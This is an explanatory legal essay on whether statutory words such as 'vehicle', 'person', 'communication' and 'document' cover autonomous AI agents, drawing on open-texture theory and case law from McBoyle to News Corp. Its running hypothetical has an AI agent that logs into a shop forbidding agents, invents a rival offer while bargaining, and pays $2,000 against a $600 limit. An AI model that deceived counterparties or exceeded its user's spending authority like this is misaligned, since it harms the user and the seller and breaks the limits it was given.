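# How Statutory Definitions Written for Earlier Technology Apply to Autonomous AI Agents

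## AI agents, statutory definitions and open texture

A statutory definition sets out what a word means or includes in a particular statute. Legislatures wrote many current definitions, and left many more words undefined, when only humans could write a letter, negotiate a price or sign in to an account. AI agents now do all of these things. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions (browsing, buying, writing, running code) towards a goal without a human approving each step. Whether a word such as "document", "person" or "access" applies to an AI agent or what it does can determine who, if anyone, has broken the law.

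### What an AI agent does, and who stands behind it

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an AI agent, the model's output goes to other software, which carries out the step the model selected, such as opening a web page or submitting a form, and returns the result so that the model can select the next step. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of official definitions, Osmond and Jego (2026) attribute the novelty of agents to this loop. On their account, a large modern model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model with a loop and permission to change a database has a great deal.

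Earlier technology also operated without supervision. A vending machine sells drinks all night, but its designer decided in advance how it would respond to each input. The user of an AI agent leaves most of the steps to the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent planning a poetry reading, which involves countless decisions the user has never considered.

Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of AI agents in any major treaty, statute or regulation. One unofficial definition, from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI that can make plans, adapt during multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight.

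The degree of human involvement varies from product to product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and graded them by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. Four of the 30 stopped for approval only at risky steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, worked without the user once it had a task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. The label therefore covers both a purchase that a human confirmed with a click and one that no human anticipated, and the law may treat the two very differently.

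An AI agent involves three parties: the developer who builds it, the deployer who puts it into service, and the user who gives it a task. One company can be all three. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares the user to someone who delegates authority to a human representative, with the prompt setting the goals and limits. The comparison leaves out the developer, who has already determined what the AI agent can do. The developer's role is often split between one company that trains the model and another that builds the AI agent around it. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to configure their own AI agents, as a case where the platform cannot anticipate every use, the business cannot inspect the model, and neither fully controls the result.

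Staufer and colleagues use verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for AI agents' computational processes and say they do not mean to imply human-like intention. This caution matters more in law than elsewhere because some statutes make liability depend on such verbs.

### How a statute defines its words

A statutory definition that uses "means" is normally complete, so the statute doesn't apply to anything outside it. A definition that uses "includes" normally adds the listed items to the word's ordinary meaning and leaves the list open. Drafters often combine the two. A park ordinance in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, defines "vehicle" as a means of conveyance of any kind, excepts baby carriages and non-motorized bicycles and tricycles, and adds a list of examples "including without limitation" trailers, sleighs and pushcarts. The exception excludes pedal bicycles and, by implication,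 leaves electric ones covered. It doesn't address roller skates, so their status depends on whether they are a "means of conveyance", which is itself unclear.

Several of the same ordinance's prohibitions, including the one on damaging benches and fences, begin "It shall be unlawful for any person to". A delivery robot that scraped a bench might well be a vehicle, but the definition of "vehicle" would not help determine which person, if any, had damaged it.

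When a statute does not define a word, courts usually start from its ordinary meaning, which is what a competent speaker would take it to mean in context. On many accounts, the relevant meaning is the one the word had when the statute was enacted. Some words also have a legal meaning that differs from their everyday one. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) gives "contract" and "trespass" as examples, and "agent" is another.

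General interpretation statutes supply default definitions for some common words, but neither the US federal Dictionary Act nor the UK's Interpretation Act 1978 defines AI agents. The Dictionary Act defines "vehicle" to include any carriage or artificial contrivance capable of serving as transport on land, and this definition applies to Acts of Congress unless the context indicates otherwise. The Interpretation Act's definitions likewise apply unless the contrary intention appears.

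### Elements, fault and the two kinds of liability

A defined word appears in a provision that sets out the elements of an offence or a claim, which are the facts that a prosecutor or claimant must prove. The case fails if any element is not proved. For example, an American statute of 1825 punished wilful obstruction of the mail or its carrier. A prosecutor had to show a person who could be a defendant, an act of obstruction, mail or a carrier on its way, and wilfulness.

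Wilfulness was the mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge or recklessness that a statute requires for liability. Some statutes require no mental element and impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault. In many legal systems, for example, a driver who exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even if he was sure he was under it.

Every defendant has to be a legal person, which is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties. A company has no thoughts, so courts rely on attribution, which means treating an act or state of mind as that of a particular legal person. When a company's manager lies to a customer, the manager has a state of mind that courts can attribute to the company.

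The same conduct can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. In a civil case the injured party sues, usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, and usually wants money or a court order. Civil claims less often require proof of a guilty mind. A negligence claim depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), called this a variable standard, under which people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what they were required to do. Courts can apply such a standard to a new technology without any change to a definition, but the claim still requires a person who owed a duty of care.

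### Open texture

Even with careful drafting, some words will not have a settled application in every case. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, made this point in 1945 while arguing against verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. He imagined a creature that passes every test for being a cat and then grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Past use of the word "cat" does not settle whether this creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody ever had a reason to decide how the word applies in such cases.

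*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of a. Waismann claimed that most, but not all, empirical concepts have open texture. He used gold as an example, but many philosophers would now dispute it on the ground that science can discover what gold is. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively correct that words for artefacts, such as "car" and "table", have open texture, and statutes contain many such words.

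Shapiro and Roberts also quote an example closer to law, from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For a long time, speakers could presuppose that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child. Once reproductive technology separated the two roles, the old use of "mother" did not determine which woman was the "real" mother. AI agents cause a similar separation. Statutes about sales or fraud tend to presuppose that whoever wants the goods also knows what the message to the seller contains, or has a human helper who does. With an AI agent, the user wants the goods but a model produces the message. When such a presupposition fails, according to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, as English speakers did with "gestational mother".

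*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating what words mean from what anyone can know. The difference is clear in a courtroom, where a judge may know every fact about an electric toy car and still not know whether it is a "vehicle".

The toy car comes from a 1958 article by Hart, who imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Schauer thinks Hart took the example from a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a statute on moving stolen vehicles between states.

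In *The Concept of Law*, Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from Waismann and argued that rules have a penumbra of uncertain cases because legislators cannot know what the future holds, which leaves their aims indeterminate. A legislator who bans vehicles from a park has decided that peace and quiet there justify excluding cars and buses, but has not weighed peace and quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy. A court faced with the toy must decide whether it is sufficiently like the plain case in the relevant respects, and Hart thought that this decision was a choice, however good the court's reasons.

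Several scholars think it is misleading to use "open texture" for both Waismann's freakish cases and Hart's everyday ones. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument that judges should have room to settle unforeseen cases in light of what is at stake. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, partly blames the English translation for the confusion, since Waismann's German phrase meant the porosity of concepts and had nothing to do with law. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, attributes to Hart the stronger thesis that law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of its language, and rejects it. Whichever reading is right, AI agents raise Hart's kind of case because they are inventions that have some features of the cases a definition plainly covers but lack others.

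In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) attacked the other half of Hart's account, the idea that a rule has a core of settled meaning. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck looks like a core example of a vehicle, yet nobody can tell whether a rule against vehicles in the park excludes it without asking what the rule is for. Fuller also imagined a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller doubted that a judge who fined the second and released the first would breach fidelity to law, even though the judge would be departing from the dictionary meaning of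 "sleep".

Schauer answers that the truck raises a problem only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule, so its words must have some meaning before anyone considers its purpose. He grants that the letter of a rule can conflict with the sensible result. This happened with the mail statute of 1825, and in 1868 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. Schauer thinks legal systems differ in how far they let judges prefer the sensible result.

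Hart and Fuller would both have a judge consider a rule's purpose in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the rule's words apply, so their disagreement matters only in cases that look plain. AI agents can also produce plain-looking cases, such as when an agent sends an email identical to one a human would have sent. A judge who looks only at the rule's words may then reach a different result from one who asks what the rule was meant to protect.

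### Vagueness, ambiguity and neutral drafting

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." A vague word, such as "heap" or "tall", has borderline cases in everyday use, and a drafter can reduce these with a numerical threshold. For example, a park rule against "heavy" vehicles becomes workable if the threshold is set at 3,000 kilograms. But that threshold doesn't settle whether a new kind of machine, such as a delivery drone, is a "vehicle".

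An ambiguous word has two or more established meanings, and the reader has to work out which one the writer meant. "Agent", for example, can mean a person with authority to act for another, or a program. The reader can usually tell which is meant from the context, and this removes the doubt.

In technology-neutral drafting, a legislature that expects change deliberately chooses broad, functional words. The European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an AI agent meets every element of the "AI system" definition. Neutral wording in one clause may still leave another hard to apply. The Act places duties on a "provider", who develops a system, and a "deployer", who uses it. Osmond and Jego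 find that the Act's definitions do not make clear what happens to that division when a deployer takes a freely downloadable model, adds a loop and connects it to a live database.

### Four kinds of statutory word

Law has to refer mainly to classes of persons, acts, things and circumstances, as Hart observed. For AI agents a slightly different sorting is more useful, by what a court has to examine:

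- Words for things, such as "document", "vehicle" and "product". The court can look at the object and ask what it is and does.
- Words for signals, such as "communication" and "publication". The court can look at what passed from one place to another, often without asking who composed it.
- Words for actors, such as "person", "author" and "agent". Here resemblance may not be enough. Software can behave exactly like a buyer and still not be something that the law treats as able to owe the price.
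- Words for acts or states of mind, such as "access", "deceive" and "knowingly". Some describe only outward events, and others have a thought built into them.

The borders are not clean. "Statement" names a signal but hints at somebody who states.

A single purchase can involve all four. A user tells an AI agent to buy a laptop for at most $600. The agent logs in to an online shop that forbids AI agents (a realistic detail, since Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as one). It messages a seller and, while bargaining, mentions a rival offer that does not exist. Then it pays $2,000. No human approved the payment or read the message before it was sent, and the user had said nothing about rival offers.

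## How courts decide whether an old word covers a new technology

Most of the statutes that bear on the laptop purchase are older than AI agents. A statute's age alone seldom decides whether it covers a new technology, as two English cases about bicycles show. *Taylor v Goodwin* (1879) held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law older than the bicycle that prohibited driving carriages furiously and endangering pedestrians. *Williams v Ellis* (1880) held that a bicycle was not a "carriage" under a law that authorised a road toll. In a 2023 judgment, Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court found the difference unsurprising because the two laws had different purposes and wording. He cited Lord Halsbury, who in 1903 contrasted taxing laws with laws that protect the public, which Halsbury said must have the widest possible scope.

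Courts use several methods to decide whether an old word covers a new technology. The methods differ in how much they rely on the word's history, the statute's purpose, the new technology's similarity to an older one, and concern about punishing someone under an unclear rule.

### Ordinary meaning at enactment

American courts usually ask what a word meant to ordinary readers when the legislature enacted it, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer defer to a government agency's interpretation. The US Supreme Court applied this original-meaning test in *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019). Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime under a contract that called him an independent contractor. He brought a class action alleging that the company paid its drivers less than the minimum wage, and New Prime asked the court to send the dispute to a private arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration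 Act of 1925 lets courts do this, but it exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. Many lawyers today take that phrase to mean a contract between an employer and an employee, and Oliveira's contract did not classify him as an employee.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Court, looked at how people used "contract of employment" in 1925. None of the dictionaries the parties cited defined the phrase, which suggested it was not yet a technical term. Dictionaries of the period treated "employment" as more or less a synonym for "work", and courts and legislatures also used the phrase for agreements with independent contractors. Congress had also used the word "workers" in the same clause, which includes contractors. The exemption therefore covered Oliveira, and the court could not use the Act to force him into arbitration.

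Gorsuch kept to the old meaning for two reasons. Judges who gave old words new meanings would risk amending statutes without the procedure the Constitution requires for legislation, and they would upset the expectations of people who had relied on the settled meaning. He also rejected New Prime's appeal to Congress's general policy of favouring arbitration, because Congress had limited that policy. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but added that Congress may design a statute to govern changing circumstances.

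A fixed meaning does not limit a word to the things that existed when the legislature used it. Leggatt illustrates fixed meaning with a statute of 1487 that required a jury of "twelve sad men". "Sad" then meant sober and discreet, so it would have been absurd for a later court to look for twelve miserable jurors. In the bicycle cases, by contrast, "carriage" could keep its old meaning and still cover a new machine. Philosophers call this the distinction between sense, which is what a word means, and reference, which is what it applies to. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to exactly the same animals, but they do not mean the same thing.

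Courts sometimes apply a word's current meaning instead of the meaning it had when the statute was passed. In *R v Munks* (1964), a man had wired a French window to give his wife a severe electric shock when she opened it. The prosecution relied on an 1861 Act against setting a "spring gun, mantrap, or other engine" to cause grievous harm. In 1861, "engine" meant any product of human ingenuity, which would have included the wires. The appeal court quashed the conviction because the word had since come to mean a machine. Leggatt considers this a mistake because the change in English usage had not narrowed the statute.

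Engineers now use the word "agent" for software, but a 1950 statute that gives powers to a company's "agent" does not cover an AI agent merely because the two share a name. Anyone who argues that the statute covers the software has to show that the software fits the meaning the word had in 1950.

This method is difficult to apply because the historical evidence often does not address the new case. Every newspaper in 1972 was both a regular edition of selected news and a bundle of printed paper, so nobody had reason to say which of these made it a newspaper. Leggatt thinks that someone in 1972 who foresaw digital editions could just as well have called them a new form of newspaper.

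The usual tools for finding a word's meaning are also less reliable than judges tend to assume. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked judges, law students and members of the public whether various objects fell under words such as "vehicle". Some participants relied on their own understanding of the word, some on a dictionary definition, and others on data about how the word is used in a corpus, a large searchable collection of texts. Dictionary definitions led to broad answers, while corpus data led to narrow ones, close to the most typical examples. Neither reliably matched people's own judgments. Tobia warns against inferring that a use lies outside a word's ordinary meaning because it doesn't appear in the corpus. That inference would always exclude a new invention, since no text written before the invention could mention it.

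### The always-speaking rule

Under the always-speaking rule, English courts presume that a statute's words apply to circumstances as they develop after enactment, unless the words, context and purpose tie the provision to the past. The passage courts quote most often on how far the rule extends comes from a dissenting judgment.

*Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v Department of Health* (1981) concerned the Abortion Act 1967, which made an abortion lawful when a "registered medical practitioner" terminated the pregnancy. Hospitals later began using a drug to induce abortions over as long as 30 hours. A nurse administered the drug on the instructions of a doctor, who was on call but not necessarily present. The House of Lords held by three to two that this was lawful. The majority took termination to mean the whole process of treatment, and reasoned that the doctor carried out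 that process by controlling it.

Lord Wilberforce dissented. He thought a court could apply an Act to new facts if they belonged to the same "genus of facts" as those Parliament had addressed, or if the Act had a clear purpose that only the extension could fulfil. In his view, courts should be less willing to extend an Act designed to be restrictive, and much less willing when the new subject is "different in kind or dimension" from the old one. They could never fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known about the new facts. He thought the Abortion Act should be read cautiously, and would have left the question about nurses to Parliament.

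The majority's result is weaker support than it may seem for treating an AI agent's steps as the acts of its user. The doctor "terminated" a pregnancy although the nurse did most of the physical work, but the doctor had decided on the treatment and given instructions for it. The user who asked for a laptop had decided on neither the invented rival offer nor the $2,000 payment.

The House of Lords adopted Wilberforce's test in *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 regulated embryos outside the body and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then developed cell nuclear replacement, a cloning technique that puts the nucleus of another cell into an egg and involves no fertilisation. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, had a strong case on the wording alone when it argued that the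 regulator therefore had no power to license research on the resulting embryos.

The Lords nevertheless held that the Act covered cloned embryos. They read the phrase about fertilisation as fixing when an embryo starts to count as one, not as a condition every embryo has to meet. Lord Bingham agreed with Wilberforce that a court may not ask what Parliament would have done. But he thought it could ask whether Parliament could rationally have intended to leave such embryos unregulated if it had known they were possible, and he answered no. The two questions are close, but Bingham's is more demanding because the court must find that the exclusion would be irrational, rather than just guess what Parliament would have preferred.

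*Quintavalle* also depends on the claim that Parliament did not know embryos could be created without fertilisation. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, a commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust, calls that claim false because the Warnock Report of 1984, which preceded the Act, had already mentioned nuclear replacement. If Parliament knew of this possibility and still wrote "fertilisation", the word looks more like a deliberate choice. The objection weakens the Lords' reading of the phrase more than their point about purpose, since it doesn't explain why a Parliament that wanted to control embryo research would have left out cloned embryos.

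The UK Supreme Court limited the rule in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners* (2023). The Value Added Tax Act 1994 applied a zero rate of tax to "newspapers". News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, claimed back more than £35 million in VAT on digital editions sold between 2010 and 2016. The court noted that the e-reader edition of *The Times* was an exact facsimile of the printed paper. A tax tribunal had found that the content was much the same in both forms, and that the zero rate existed to promote literacy, spread knowledge and support informed public debate, which a digital edition does as well as a printed one.

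News Corp still lost. European law required courts to read exemptions from the tax strictly and barred Britain from extending its zero rates beyond those in force at the end of 1975. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows, who gave the main judgment, asked what had defined a newspaper at that date. They answered that it came in printed, physical form and that its buyer needed no separate device to read it. A digital edition had neither feature, and tax law classed it as a service rather than goods, so they concluded that it differed in kind from a printed newspaper. Newspapers typeset by computer or carrying colour photographs would still have qualified, and newspapers on a substitute for paper probably would have too.

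The zero rate's purpose of informing public debate was not enough to support the claim, because an online rolling news service also serves that purpose and nobody suggested that it was a newspaper. Parliament extended the zero rate to electronic editions in May 2020, which would have been unnecessary if the word "newspaper" had already covered them.

Wilberforce's test does not specify how a court should recognise a difference "in kind". The Upper Tribunal, an intermediate court, described a newspaper as an edition containing curated news. Under that description, a digital edition is the same kind of thing in a new medium, so the tribunal ruled for News Corp. The Supreme Court included the medium in its description and reached the opposite result. In a dispute about an AI agent, one side can describe it as more automation of a familiar sort and the other as the first machine to make the decisions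 itself, and both descriptions will be true. European law gave the judges in *News Corp* a reason to prefer the narrower description, but many statutes provide no such reason.

Leggatt agreed that News Corp should lose but rejected the always-speaking rule as a general doctrine because he thought it failed to distinguish between different kinds of change. He accepted that courts should apply present-day values to a word such as "cruelty", and present-day science to "bodily harm", which the House of Lords held in 1997 could include psychiatric illness. But he thought they should not give a word a meaning it has acquired since enactment. In his view, the invention of a new technology should not affect how a court interprets a rule, so a court should ask the same question about a skateboard in Hart's park as it would if skateboards were older than the rule.

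His own reason for ruling against News Corp was the kind of statute involved. Parliament had zero-rated oranges but not orange juice, and chocolate cakes but not chocolate-covered biscuits. The list follows so little logic that a court has no principle for arguing that another item belongs on it.

Both approaches produced the same result in *News Corp*, but they could produce different results in a case about an AI agent under an ordinary regulatory statute that no rule requires courts to read strictly. The majority's presumption would somewhat help the side arguing that the statute applies, while Leggatt's approach would not.

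### Likeness in function

Another method compares the new technology with one that the statute plainly covers. The US Supreme Court relied on this method in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo charged a monthly fee to let people watch broadcast television over the internet, without a licence from the owners of the programmes. When a subscriber picked a programme, a server assigned her one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse, saved a copy in a folder reserved for her, and streamed that copy to her a few seconds behind the broadcast. Even subscribers watching the same programme each had a separate antenna and copy.

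The Copyright Act of 1976 gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to "perform" a work "publicly". Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment, that the subscriber did the performing, and that a stream only one person could receive was private.

Justice Breyer, writing for a six-to-three majority, found that the Act's wording did not clearly separate those who perform from those who supply equipment, so he turned to its history. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which put up antennas on high ground and ran cables to homes, did not "perform" the programmes they carried. Congress amended the Act in 1976 largely to overturn those decisions. Breyer thought Aereo was overwhelmingly like the cable companies Congress had in mind.

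The cable systems transmitted all the time, while Aereo's equipment stayed idle until a subscriber clicked. Breyer replied that neither subscribers nor broadcasters could see this difference, and he said much the same of Aereo's separate antennas and copies. If such differences mattered, he reasoned, a cable company could escape the Act by rebuilding its equipment. He limited the decision to services like Aereo's and left others, such as cloud storage, for later cases.

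Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought the majority had skipped the question of who performed. He argued that a company infringes copyright directly only through a volitional act aimed at the protected work, which usually depends on who chose the work. A copy shop is not directly liable when a customer photocopies a protected picture, because the customer chose the picture, whereas Netflix chooses the films it offers. Scalia compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He did not think that this made the service lawful, since the broadcasters could still argue that Aereo was liable for helping its subscribers infringe. He objected that the Court had replaced a rule with an improvised standard, "looks-like-cable-TV", that nobody could apply to the next invention.

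A later ruling gave the complaint some support. Aereo sought the licence the Act offers cable systems, but a federal district court refused because a company can perform like a cable system without being one under the licensing provisions. Aereo's resemblance to a cable system had subjected it to the Act's prohibition without qualifying it for the licence that lets cable companies operate despite that prohibition.

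Both Scalia's and Breyer's approaches in *Aereo* would be hard to apply to an AI agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange an evening's entertainment, and it finds and streams a pirated film. The user, developer and deployer did not choose the film, so none of them is the answer to Scalia's question about who chose the work. Under Breyer's approach, a court would compare the service with an existing one, but it could pick a cinema or a search engine, and the copyright consequences differ.

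### Strict reading of penal statutes

Courts are more cautious when the result may be prison. The leading American example is the US Supreme Court case *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which probably inspired Hart's park example. McBoyle had transported an aeroplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A trial court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine under a 1919 Act on stolen motor vehicles. The Act's definition of "motor vehicle" listed automobiles, trucks and motorcycles and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails.

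Justice Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court, reversed the conviction. He accepted that "vehicle" could include aircraft and that Congress had sometimes used the word that way. But in everyday speech it meant something that moves on land, as did every item on the Act's list. Holmes admitted that a thief is unlikely to consult the statute first, but he thought the law should still give "fair warning" in language that ordinary people understand. In his view, a court should not extend the Act to aircraft just because the same policy seemed to apply, or because Congress would probably have chosen broader words if it had considered aircraft.

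That last step rules out much of what the House of Lords did in *Quintavalle*. It also had better support in the aeroplane case than it would have in a case about AI agents. As Holmes noted, aeroplanes were well known in 1919, so Congress could have mentioned them, and its silence is some evidence that it meant to leave them out. A court can't draw that inference from a statute written before anyone had imagined the machine in question.

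American lawyers now connect *McBoyle* with the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule rests on fair warning and on the idea that legislatures, not judges, should decide what is a crime. Judges disagree about how much doubt the rule requires. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court reserved it for "grievous" ambiguity, while Justice Gorsuch argued in *Wooden v. United States* (2022) that any reasonable doubt left after ordinary interpretation should be enough. Lenity can also matter in a civil case, because when one statute provides for both prosecution and private lawsuits, its words have the same meaning in both. This bears on Amazon's suit against Perplexity over the Comet browser.

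The fair-warning argument assumes that ordinary people read rules by their words. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested a similar assumption. Participants judged incidents that varied separately in whether they violated a rule's text and whether they violated its purpose. Fuller's memorial truck, for instance, violates only the text. Both factors influenced whether participants thought someone had broken the rule, and text had more influence overall. Purpose had more influence when the conditions encouraged spontaneous judgment than when they encouraged analysis, and text had less. Holmes was therefore right that people get most of their warning from a rule's words. But most aeroplane thieves would still have known they were committing a crime, because people also get some warning from a rule's purpose, especially if they have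 not stopped to think about the wording.

The argument about who should define crimes does not depend on how people read, and courts in Germany and the Netherlands faced it when people began to take electricity without paying. German law defined theft as the taking of another person's movable "thing" (*Sache*). In 1899 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that a thing had to be a physical object and that nobody had shown electricity to be one. Taking someone else's lighting gas was theft because gas is a substance that fills space, but the court would not punish the taking of electricity by analogy, however valuable the electricity was.

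The German parliament first debated a bill on 27 February 1900 and passed it less than a month later, on 23 March, according to an index of parliamentary proceedings, Reichstagsprotokolle's *Elektrizität*. The resulting *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900) made it a separate offence to draw electrical energy from someone else's installation, with intent to appropriate it, through a conductor not meant for the regular supply.

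In 1921, the Dutch supreme court, the Hoge Raad, held that electricity could be stolen under a law that defined theft as taking any "good" (*goed*) belonging to another. A dentist in The Hague had used a knitting needle to stop his electricity meter. The court upheld his conviction, reasoning that people can produce, control and transfer electricity, that it has monetary value, and that the offence of theft exists to protect what people own.

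The two nouns explain only part of the difference. "Good" suggests value more readily than "thing" does, but around 1970 an East German court read *Sache*, the same noun the Reichsgericht had read, as including electricity, reasoning that the criminal code protected socialist property whatever its material form. The courts differed in how far they would let the purpose of a criminal statute shape their reading of its words.

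Each approach had a drawback. Until the 1900 Act, people in Germany could take electricity without committing theft, and the Act was narrow. It might not have covered the Dutch dentist, who seems to have drawn his current through the ordinary wiring. The Hoge Raad left no such gap, but it convicted a man under a reading that no Dutch legislator had approved. For AI agents, the choice also depends on whether a legislature can act as fast as Germany's did and describe the new conduct as precisely as it could describe tapping a wire.

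### The extension argument

Lawyers who want an old word to cover a new technology tend to rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The statutory word names a function.
2. The new technology performs that function.
3. Covering the technology serves the statute's purpose.
4. No rule of strict reading forbids it.

Courts sometimes conclude that an old word covers a new technology. The Dutch Supreme Court, the Hoge Raad, held that electricity was a "good" that could be stolen. It reasoned that a good was anything people could control, transfer and value, that electricity met all three conditions, and that the offence of theft existed to protect property. The court also thought that the word itself included electricity, so it did not see itself as punishing by analogy.

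Courts that look to a word's ordinary meaning at enactment are most likely to dispute premise 1, because some words name a form or a material as well as a use. Holmes read "vehicle" this way, as did the Reichsgericht with "thing" and the majority in *News Corp* with "newspaper". A textualist who accepts premises 1 and 2 hardly needs premise 3, because the words already settle the matter.

Scalia's dissent in *Aereo* attacks premise 2. He agreed that somebody performed the programmes when a subscriber pressed the button, but denied that it was Aereo. The same objection can be made to any argument from functional similarity when several parties contribute to a result, as a developer, a deployer and a user do when an AI agent acts.

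Premise 3 matters most under the always-speaking rule, and a strong enough purpose can make up for a weak premise 1. In *Quintavalle*, the House of Lords extended the definition of an embryo even though it described how an embryo comes about rather than what it does. Premise 3 fails when the purpose would also cover things that the statute clearly leaves out, as happened with online news in *News Corp*. Lenity and the strict reading of tax exemptions both bear on premise 4, and they can defeat an extension even when the other three premises hold.

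In the laptop purchase, the argument is strongest for the message to the seller. "Communication" plausibly names a function, passing information, and the message performed it. For "person", premise 1 is already doubtful, because the law defines a legal person by rights and duties, not by a function such as bargaining.

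## "Document", "writing" and "instrument"

In 1970 most people would have taken "document" to mean a piece of paper with writing on it. By 2000 English courts had applied the word to a tape recording, a company's database and a page of text on a television screen, and had come to define a document by its function of holding information that someone can later retrieve. AI agents produce a great deal of such information, so the noun easily covers their records, but the verbs used with it, such as "make" and "falsify", are harder to apply.

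### Tapes and databases

The early cases were about discovery, the stage of a civil case at which each side must let the other inspect its relevant documents. *Grant v Southwestern and County Properties Ltd* (1975) concerned a tape recording of a telephone conversation. Five years earlier, an Australian judge had held that a tape was not a document because nobody could inspect its contents by eye. Mr Justice Walton disagreed. He traced the word to the Latin *documentum*, something that instructs or informs, and imagined two litigants who record the same conversation, one on tape and the other in shorthand. He thought it would be absurd if only the shorthand note counted as a document, especially since a private shorthand also needs a key. The need for a machine made no difference in principle, he reasoned, because otherwise a litigant could escape discovery by keeping his papers on microdots.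 The other side could inspect the tape by listening to it and making its own recording.

Mr Justice Vinelott (1990) applied this reasoning to computers in *Derby v Weldon (No 9)*. Some of the defendants wanted access to the database of a company suing them, partly because printouts of its trades with unrelated customers would have filled 75 ring binders. Vinelott could find no clear line between a digital tape and a database. He held that a database is a document so far as it contains information that someone can retrieve and convert into readable form.

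Vinelott thought the harder question was how the other side could inspect the company's computer records. An opponent could not simply sit down at the company's computer, because he might also find irrelevant or legally privileged material there. Some old diskettes could be read only once more. The company could recover some records only by reprogramming the computer. Vinelott thought a court could order it to do so, because otherwise a dishonest litigant who expected a lawsuit could hide his records by changing his programs.

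Other courts soon applied the wide meaning outside discovery. In *Alliance and Leicester Building Society v Ghahremani and others* (1992), Mr Justice Hoffmann held that a solicitor who deleted information from an office computer's disc had broken a court order not to destroy or alter certain documents. In 1997 a Scottish court held that a warrant to seize documents in a drugs case covered a palm-sized electronic diary.

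### A page on a television screen

Victor Chandler, a bookmaker in Gibraltar, wanted to advertise to British customers on Teletext, a service of text pages broadcast alongside television channels. The Betting and Gaming Duties Act 1981 made it an offence to knowingly issue, circulate or distribute "any advertisement or other document" inviting bets with a bookmaker abroad. The wording dated from 1952 and was meant to protect betting duty revenue. The company asked the High Court to declare in advance that its plan was lawful.

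Mr Justice Lightman (1999), in *Victor Chandler International Ltd*, granted the declaration. In his view, a document was a material object that contained information. The databases in Gibraltar and at Teletext were therefore documents, but a page on a viewer's screen was not, and the bookmaker would be sending only electrical impulses. He compared this to reading a message aloud to someone who writes it down. He accepted that the Act was always speaking and that the plan had the same practical effect as distributing documents. But Parliament had made a document part of the offence, and he thought extending the Act to cover the plan would require "reconstruction", which was a job for Parliament.

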